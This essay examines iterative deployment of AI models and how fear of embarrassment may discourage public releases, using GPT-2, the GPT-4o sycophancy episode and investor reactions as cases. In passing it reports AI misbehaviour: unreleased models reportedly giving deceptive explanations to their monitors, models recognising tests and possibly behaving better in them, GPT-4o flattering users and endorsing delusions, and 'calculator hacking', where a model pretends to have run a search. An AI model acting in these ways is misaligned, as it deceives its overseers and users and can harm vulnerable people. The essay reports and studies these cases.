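# Fear of embarrassment and the case for releasing AI models publicly

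## Iterative deployment and the ways a model can be released

Iterative deployment means releasing AI models to the public in steps, so that developers and society learn from each release how to handle the next. Suppose a chatbot confuses teaspoons with tablespoons whenever it scales up a recipe. Cooks notice, some of them complain, and the developer corrects the fault before releasing the next model. But a company may not keep releasing its best models publicly, since the same mistakes can also reach a newspaper, a court or a regulator.

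The idea of iterative deployment comes mostly from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the strategy was "quite controversial at the time" and has since "become the industry standard". He is not a neutral judge of that. The history still matters, partly because OpenAI has given more than one account of it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

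In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It was weak by later standards. It needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Still, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not publish the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version instead, and conceded that other researchers could probably rebuild the large one.

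In May 2019 OpenAI turned this refusal into a schedule it called "staged release", under which it would publish larger and larger versions, allowing time after each to look for harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up* lists the February version at 124 million parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training), the May version at 355 million, the August version at 774 million and the full model at 1,558 million. Four research institutions studied the full model before its release. Researchers at one of them, Cornell University, found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI released the full model some months later, having seen no significant misuse of the smaller ones, as it explained in a comment to a US government agency (OpenAI, 2024).

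From June 2020, OpenAI gave developers and researchers access to the successor, GPT-3, through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's answer back. The company kept the weights, the file of parameters needed to run the model. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for research, and that running the model itself would let it tighten or cut off access when something went wrong. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and studies the staged release and the interface together, as departures from the field's habit of putting its software online for anyone to copy.

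In March 2022, after nearly two years of outside use, OpenAI admitted in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had guessed wrong about a good deal. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, meaning organised campaigns of misleading political content. The hundreds of actors it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of aims, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's texts because earlier propagandists had relied on long articles, but a pilot study showed that such caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse the company saw in practice, so it began to write its own.

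This is the best early evidence that developers learn things from a model's use that they don't learn from research. But it is a company's account of its own product, and it included no incident statistics that an outsider could check.

### The quarrel over what GPT-2 was

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out the practice as a general principle. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to such systems is better than a sudden one, because people and institutions can adapt, and regulators can act, while the stakes are still low. It said that deploying weaker versions first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It also said it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because releases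 were empowering malicious actors.

OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasted two views of how AI develops. In the "discontinuous" view, AI goes from toy problems to transforming the world at a single moment. All a developer can do is rehearse for that moment by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they deserve. In the "continuous" view, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now holds the continuous view, and it gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example of the discontinuous one.

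Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-authored both the May 2019 update on staged release and the 2022 account of GPT-3, objected to that example. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his reply that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this rested on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. His larger worry was that if OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 counts as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a later model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

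The documents mostly support Brundage. OpenAI explained in May 2019 that the stages would give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects on society, which is very close to its later doctrine of iterative deployment. Its 2024 comment described GPT-2 as part of its experience with that approach. But the February 2019 announcement set out no stages, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May plan as a revision of OpenAI's stance. So OpenAI held GPT-2 back for about three months before it adopted a staged release. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, has since partly agreed with Brundage. He called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

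People use "iterative deployment" for two policies. One is to release a model as soon as it is ready and learn from whatever goes wrong. The other is to release a little, observe the results, and then release more. A company that holds a model back for some months while partners test it may be following the second policy, so delay alone does not show that the company has given up on stepwise release. Never taking the next step with a model, or a line of models, would show that.

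Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

### Who can see a failure, and who can publish it

There are several levels of access between keeping a model internal and letting anyone download it. They differ in who can notice bad behaviour and who is free to report it publicly.

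| Form of access | Who can observe a failure | Who can publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Employees, and the company's own monitoring | The company; employees, if they leak or blow the whistle |
| Restricted release | The company, and selected partners or vetted users | The company; outsiders, as far as their agreement allows |
| Public release through a product or interface | Each user, in their own sessions; the company, across all of them | Anyone |
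| Public release as downloadable weights | Anyone who runs a copy; the company, mostly through others' reports | Anyone |

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do research. Researchers disagree about whether the term also covers models that the public can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for systems available only to the organisation that developed them, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) does much the same. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition because a model can do sensitive work inside a company while the public uses it too. It uses "unreleased model" for a model that outsiders cannot get.

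The broader sense is more useful for thinking about feedback. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. Customers never get these permissions, so they will not find a fault that appears only when a model can start a training run, however many of them use the public version.

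An unreleased model isn't necessarily in use inside the company either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes a research stage, in which staff train and test a model in sealed-off computer environments, from internal deployment, in which employees use it "for practical work".

The company largely controls what outsiders learn about either stage. Kwon and Casper describe information as flowing only outward, and only when the company chooses, though this is slightly too strong because employees also talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.) According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the most advanced internal systems were reportedly giving deceptive explanations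 to satisfy the people monitoring them. A leak like this can raise an alarm, but outside researchers still cannot run the model to check the claim.

Restricted release lets a selected few do that. GPT-2's research partners are an early example, and the Cornell researchers published their results in *Foreign Affairs* while the full model was still unreleased. Restricted release can also be a brief stage before public release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that the model went first to organisations in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme in September 2026, and that paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days.

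When a company releases a model publicly through a product or interface, any user can post a screenshot of its output, and the company can see patterns across accounts that no single user can. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI gives the example of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to detect them and disrupt their operations. It noted that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI.

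Releasing a model's weights for download lets outside researchers examine it more closely than any other form of release does, but it also leaves the developer least able to see how people use it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change or recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it. A six-month lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is fast than when it is slow.

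Capability is harder to measure from outside. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relayed the Axios finding that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were "far more capable" than the public ones, but this rests on the word of insiders. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) offered some firmer evidence. It reported that a mathematician had used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and that the communities behind the proof-checking tools Lean and Mathlib said they had verified the proof. This suggests a wide gap between unreleased and public models but doesn't measure it. Exame also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week before the Axios report. A company can keep releasing models in steps while its internal models are well ahead of the public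 ones.

Some researchers expect the gap between internal and public models to grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked people in the field what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release, though the sample is too small to carry much weight. Companies would have reasons unrelated to embarrassment for keeping a model internal, since they could use it to speed up their own research and stop rivals from training cheaper models on its outputs. One participant expected companies to sell smaller models derived from the big one and never release the big one itself.

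### The objection from embarrassment

A visible failure is bad behaviour by a model that people outside the company learn about and attribute to the company. Embarrassment pressure is the reputational, legal and political harm a company expects from a visible failure.

In its simplest form, the objection to iterative deployment is that it discourages the releases it needs. Public release is supposed to help by making failures visible, but visible failures harm the company, which can avoid much of that harm by keeping its best models restricted or internal. The public would then no longer find the failures of the most capable models, and society would get no practice with them before they matter.

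A company might withhold a model for fear of embarrassment even if the model isn't dangerous, but it might also have other reasons. When OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, it cited concerns raised by its own researchers, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Fear of a scandal could have led to the same announcement, so the decision to withhold a model does not by itself reveal the motive.

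## How public release is meant to reveal and repair failures

The argument for iterative deployment rests on six premises:

1. Some failures appear only when a great many people use a model.
2. Early models fail at a tolerable cost.
3. The developer notices the failures and repairs them.
4. People outside the company notice them too, and adapt.
5. The lessons carry over to the next model.
6. Companies keep releasing models, and keep their failures observable, even though failures cost them.

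OpenAI has defended some version of each of the first five. On adaptation, for example, Altman wrote that society needs time to contend with "each successive level of AI capability". OpenAI has compared AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced things like seatbelts.

The sixth premise, that companies will release their models, usually goes unstated because people who defend iterative deployment tend to describe only what a company learns after release. Embarrassment pressure gives reason to doubt this premise, since companies might avoid public release even if it is an excellent way to find faults.

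### The arithmetic of rare failures

Public use reveals faults that tests miss, partly because it involves many more conversations. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of a million. If *p* is that failure rate and *n* is the number of conversations, the chance that every conversation avoids such a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Who talks to the model | Conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
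|---|---|---|
| The company's testers | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Selected partners | 100,000 | about 9.5% |
| The public | 10 million | over 99.99% |

These are the chances that the failure happens, but someone must also notice and report it. Suppose users notice and report only 1% of occurrences. There is then one reported failure per 100 million conversations on average, and the chance that 10 million public conversations produce even one report falls to about 9.5%. The partners' 100,000 conversations offer the same chance of finding the failure if somebody checks every one. The developer may therefore learn no more from a public release in which hardly anyone reports failures than from a far smaller trial with careful readers.

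A popular product has much more traffic than this. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had held one conversation a week, a once-in-a-million failure would have happened about 500 times a week and led to about five reports. The company might not have noticed those five among all the other complaints.

The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Real conversations aren't independent, because when someone posts a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, thousands of people try it. If once-in-a-million failures came in clusters of ten, 10 million conversations would contain one cluster on average, and the chance of seeing any failure would drop from over 99.99% to about 63%. Reports also cluster, which helps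 the developer, because users who see a widely shared screenshot look for the same fault.

Some conversations are also riskier than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own probability of producing a bad answer. A prompt that a model almost always refuses may still get a dangerous answer one time in a thousand, and a few such prompts can account for most of the risk. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the ten riskiest prompts in a small test to estimate the risk from the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A developer can therefore forecast some rare failures without releasing the model, but it has to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for, such as giving instructions for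 making a particular poison.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried a method that depends less on guessing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and searched the replies for bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had listed. They conceded that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is about 9.5%.

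Models can also often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts and asking which came from tests. It identified at least 98.9% of those from every kind of conventional test, and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with customers, and a larger test won't expose that fault. GPT-5.2 found the simulated conversations much harder to tell from real ones, but OpenAI could build them only because the public had already had the conversations they were based on.

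### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. After the April update, it flattered users by praising their bad ideas, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of everything else.

The fault came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company has a model write answers, rates them, and adjusts the model to write more answers like the highly rated ones. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT to the ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that adding this feedback, together with other changes, had weakened the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy.

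The tests before release mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it and were more likely to come back to it every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

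Some of OpenAI's expert testers disagreed with the numbers. OpenAI wrote that they had said the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI launched the model knowing that experienced staff were uneasy, and without its own test for sycophancy, which might have settled the question.

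OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Others reported worse responses, including support for outright delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two, according to Fortune (2025).

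OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called the first "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second and likened it to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down.

In the longer review, OpenAI described changes to its release process, most of them promised rather than finished. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and give feedback before launch. It would also announce small updates and list their known limitations, which it had failed to do this time because it expected the change to be subtle.

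### What the case supports

The update's flattery was common enough to appear in a small test, so the arithmetic of rare failures hardly applies to it. The small group in the A/B test had encountered the flattery and liked it. OpenAI needed a better measurement more than it needed additional conversations, and Anthropic had already built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The public release settled an argument inside OpenAI, because managers can discount a few colleagues' sense that a model feels off more easily than they can discount a weekend of public mockery.

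The slower harms are better evidence that some failures appear only in wide use. In March 2025, before the update, Altman and other leaders of OpenAI received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. When OpenAI looked for such signs later that year, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people, but a trial with 1,000 users would on average include fewer than one of them. A small trial could therefore miss these symptoms altogether, especially if they build up over weeks of conversation. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms.

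These cases also count against the premise that early models do only tolerable harm when they fail. For most people the April update was a few days' annoyance. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. We can't blame all of this on an update that lasted less than a week, and we can't tell from a newspaper's count how many of these crises would have happened anyway, but it is still hard to call the harm tolerable.

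OpenAI repaired the visible fault within days by restoring a version from late March, but the rest of the repair took months. The restored version was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company did not train directly against sycophancy until GPT-5, in August, when it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update in October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, which cut unsatisfactory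 responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. These are the company's own measurements, but Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

Users and journalists exposed the behaviour, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explained it and pointed to areas that might need more oversight. Adaptation was messier, because some people had grown used to the flattering model and wanted to keep it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, paying customers asked for it back, and the company agreed. OpenAI (2026) later announced that the model would be retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. More than 20,000 people signed petitions in protest, according to The Decoder, which also quoted Altman's remark that some users "really love" the model while it was causing other users harm. A developer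 that only listens to its users can't count on hearing about this kind of failure, because users' ratings had helped to produce it.

Judging by GPT-5, this lesson seems to have carried over, at least for a while, but an earlier one had not. In 2020 OpenAI's staff noticed that people were becoming emotionally dependent on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together. Yet in its May 2025 review, OpenAI said it hadn't seen as much reliance on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year before, and admitted that this use had not been "a primary focus". A company can evidently learn something from use, act on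 it, and still fail to build it into the tests for its next product. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily use by 5%.

OpenAI published a candid account of its mistake and released a stronger model three months later, which mildly supports the unstated premise. But OpenAI could largely reverse this failure in a day, and a company's incentives may be quite different when it can't.

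### Trager's objection: the steps may be too large

Robert Trager objects that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes. His concern is whether lessons from one model apply to the next. If a developer has changed little since the last model, it can guess what caused a new fault, reuse its old tests, and go back to a similar version. All three are less likely to be possible when the new model differs greatly from the old one.

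The GPT-4o case shows why small steps are useful, but also that they don't guarantee safety. OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. It now thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI concluded in its review that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". But because the steps were small, it could compare the new version with its predecessor, find a likely cause within days, and restore the old version.

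There is now some evidence on how well lessons from one model apply to closely related ones. Williams and colleagues used conversations with one GPT-5 model to predict how often the next would misbehave, in 20 categories such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about what it had done. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, they also tried simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and their simulation was no more accurate overall. This is encouraging for iterative deployment, since it means that successive models misbehaved in much the same ways.

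One forecast was far too low. The researchers had discovered a behavior they called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They mainly blamed differences between their simulated environment and the real one, which they think better engineering can reduce. They also warned that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, which is the situation Trager has in mind.

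OpenAI concedes part of Trager's point in its statement on safety, which calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A better reply is that a company partly controls the size of the steps. Releasing every model it builds keeps each public step as small as its research allows, whereas if it withholds three models in a row and then releases the fourth, the public and outside researchers face the whole jump at once. Trager's objection is therefore a reason to release more often, and it becomes more serious if fear of embarrassment makes companies release less.

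Long gaps would also make the evidence from past use less useful. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. Their predicted rates were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average with recent ChatGPT conversations, and about 2.4 with WildChat. The older conversations also came from a different group of users, so age may not explain the whole difference. Even so, public conversations two or three years old still had some value for forecasting.

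### Chaudhry's objection: the public meets the harm first

Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before developers have fully mitigated them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do this.

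The comparison with other industries is too strong, because A/B tests are standard practice for software, though most software doesn't advise people in a crisis. OpenAI can also point to the precautions it takes before release. It began both GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT as private trials with few users. By November 2026, it required one safety review before a model could move from research to employee use and another before outsiders could use it, and said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards.

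A more basic reply is that delaying the release doesn't spare the public from a fault that tests can't find. People will meet it later, possibly in a more capable model that they depend on more heavily.

That reply works only for faults that the developer couldn't have found before release. It doesn't excuse faults that staff had already noticed, which was at least partly the case with the GPT-4o update. Krueger said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Chaudhry is right about such cases, and a developer that releases a model despite its own testers' doubts can't justify the decision by citing the value of learning from use.

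OpenAI's plan for trials with volunteers partly answers his objection, since volunteers know they are testing something. But there will be fewer volunteers than ordinary users, and they may be less vulnerable than people who come to a chatbot in distress. In 100,000 conversations, they would have only about a one-in-ten chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

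### Failures that cannot be undone

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, but this couldn't undo the responses people had already received. That limit hardly matters for most faults, but for a few it is the most important concern.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations and a 63% chance of appearing in 10 million public ones. If the failure is a ruined recipe, this is a good reason to release the model, because a user will probably run into the fault and the company can fix it. If the failure helps someone make a dangerous virus, releasing the model creates a 63% chance of a disaster, and the developer learns of the fault from the disaster itself. Jones and colleagues likewise write that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic".

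OpenAI accepts that there are such cases, and Altman gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. OpenAI expects that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable even given its benefits. It says it would then probably test the model in secure settings, and might limit it to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

This is a sensible answer, but it limits the argument for iterative deployment to failures that people can recover from. For the most dangerous models, the developer would need evidence from sources other than wide public use. It would also have to decide which models are that dangerous before releasing them widely, and a company that mainly feared bad headlines would have an incentive to underestimate the danger.

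## What a visible failure costs a company

When a model fails in public, its developer may have to compensate the people it hurt. The developer may also lose customers, investors or political goodwill, even if the failure hurt nobody. Fear of embarrassment covers both kinds of loss, but only compensation depends directly on how much harm the model did.

The pressure a failure puts on a company is *p* × (*H* + *V*), where *p* is the chance that outsiders learn of the failure and attribute it to the company. *H* is what the company then pays for the harm, measured as the amount it would pay the injured person in a settlement that nobody else ever heard about. *V*, the visibility penalty, is everything else the company loses once other people find out.

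A company that hides a failure avoids both the damage from publicity (*V*) and the compensation it would owe for the harm (*H*), since people can't claim compensation if they don't know what hurt them. But *H* rises with the harm, so a company can reduce it by building safer models, while *V* depends more on how newsworthy the failure is.

| Failure | Payment for harm | Visibility penalty |
|---|---|---|
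| A chatbot gives a rude but harmless answer, and the screenshot spreads | None | The whole cost |
| A chatbot's advice seriously injures one user | Large | Possibly large too, if the press covers it |
| A model does widespread harm that nobody traces to it | None | None |
| The company finds a fault before it hurts anyone, and reports it | None | The whole cost, which silence would have avoided |

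The cost of a serious injury is the hardest to divide into payment for the harm and a penalty for the failure being visible. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which make the company pay more than the victim lost. This excess can cover similar injuries that nobody traces to the model, even though it looks like a visibility penalty in a single case. If people trace only one in four such injuries to the model, a company that pays four times the harm in each traced case pays, on average, for exactly the harm it does.

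A company feels no pressure over harm that nobody traces to it, however many people suffer. Faults that a company finds and reports itself are the most awkward case for iterative deployment, which depends on companies telling others what they find. OpenAI's candid review of the flattering GPT-4o update isn't an example of this, because users had already exposed the fault.

### Investors

In February 2023 Google demonstrated Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, and the chatbot got a fact wrong. The error hurt nobody, so any loss it caused was visibility penalty, as defined above. The error contributed to the biggest fall in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, in more than three months, according to Bloomberg's *Market Mania for Everything AI Faces China, Google Reality Check* (2023). Alphabet lost roughly $100 billion of market value in a day. By May its shares were higher than before the demonstration,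 and Google had released Bard anyway.

The error may have cost Google money even though the shares recovered, because they might have risen further without it. It is also unclear how much of the $100 billion fall was due to embarrassment. Investors were trying to judge whether Google could compete with Microsoft and OpenAI, and a flawless but dull demonstration might have disappointed them too.

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news affected a company's share price. They estimate what the share would have returned without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from its actual return. The sum of these differences over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents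 at five US banks and financial firms. Five firms are far too few to generalise from, and the firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than the others.

The larger literature on cyberattacks gives a reason to distrust large estimates of losses. Share prices swing more than usual around bad news, and different companies' shares often move together. A study that ignores these patterns can mistake chance for an effect. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, corrected for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant loss across the market, although earlier researchers had found one.

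A rival's gains can also distort the estimate. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel lifting the shares of its competitor AMD. Measuring Intel against an index that includes AMD would then make Intel's loss look larger than it was. The same could happen with Google and Microsoft.

Investors can also value a company less because of failures that haven't happened yet. Suppose a company earns $100 million every year and investors want a 10% return, which makes it worth $1 billion. If they come to expect AI failures to cost it $1 million a year on average, its value falls to $990 million. If fear of a rare but enormous failure also makes them want a 10.5% return, its value falls to about $943 million, with most of the total drop due to the higher return.

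Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared companies' stock returns after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. Over about two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the best-rated fifth about +1%. Scores for data privacy and security mattered most. Analysts hadn't cut their earnings forecasts for the badly rated companies, so Ceccarelli and Wang concluded that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk of a disaster. They left out technology firms, so their result is about companies that use AI and may not apply to those that develop it.

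### Which harms companies tell investors about

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must disclose material risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures in *Whose Risks Count?* to see which AI harms worry companies financially. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Claude models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, and a human coder checked samples.

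The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. For each incident, they checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk and whether it did so in its next filing.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

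Two incidents from November 2024 show how incidents were matched to the risks disclosed in company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings before or after.

Across the whole set of incidents, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the news ecosystem and concentration of power. Some companies disclose more types of risk than others, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents to see what chance would produce. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand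 for 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms, compared with 54% and 29% expected by chance.

This fits the example of a widespread harm that nobody traces to a model. If an algorithm denies someone a loan, that person can complain or sue, but hardly anyone can claim damages because public debate got worse. The researchers saw what companies disclosed, not what they paid, so they couldn't tell whether the social harms cost companies nothing or had costs that companies didn't disclose.

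Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, less than 2%. Fear of a visibility penalty could explain that, but so could company size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and the researchers suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company that large. Disclosure has also become more common. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 68% of incidents in 2022, but that share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026.

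Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company has already disclosed the risk. Early, vague warnings may therefore reduce the penalty for a visible failure without making a company's models any safer.

The figures leave out private companies. OpenAI had more incidents to its name than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic had many too.

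### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares when they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It must now make regular disclosures to public investors, and shareholders can bring claims against it if they think it misled them. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

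Public shareholders have little power to punish Anthropic by voting. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But shareholders can sell, and Anthropic has reason to care if they do. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September. It may also want to borrow, and lenders watch the share price. Its staff own shares too, so a scandal can now cost them money overnight.

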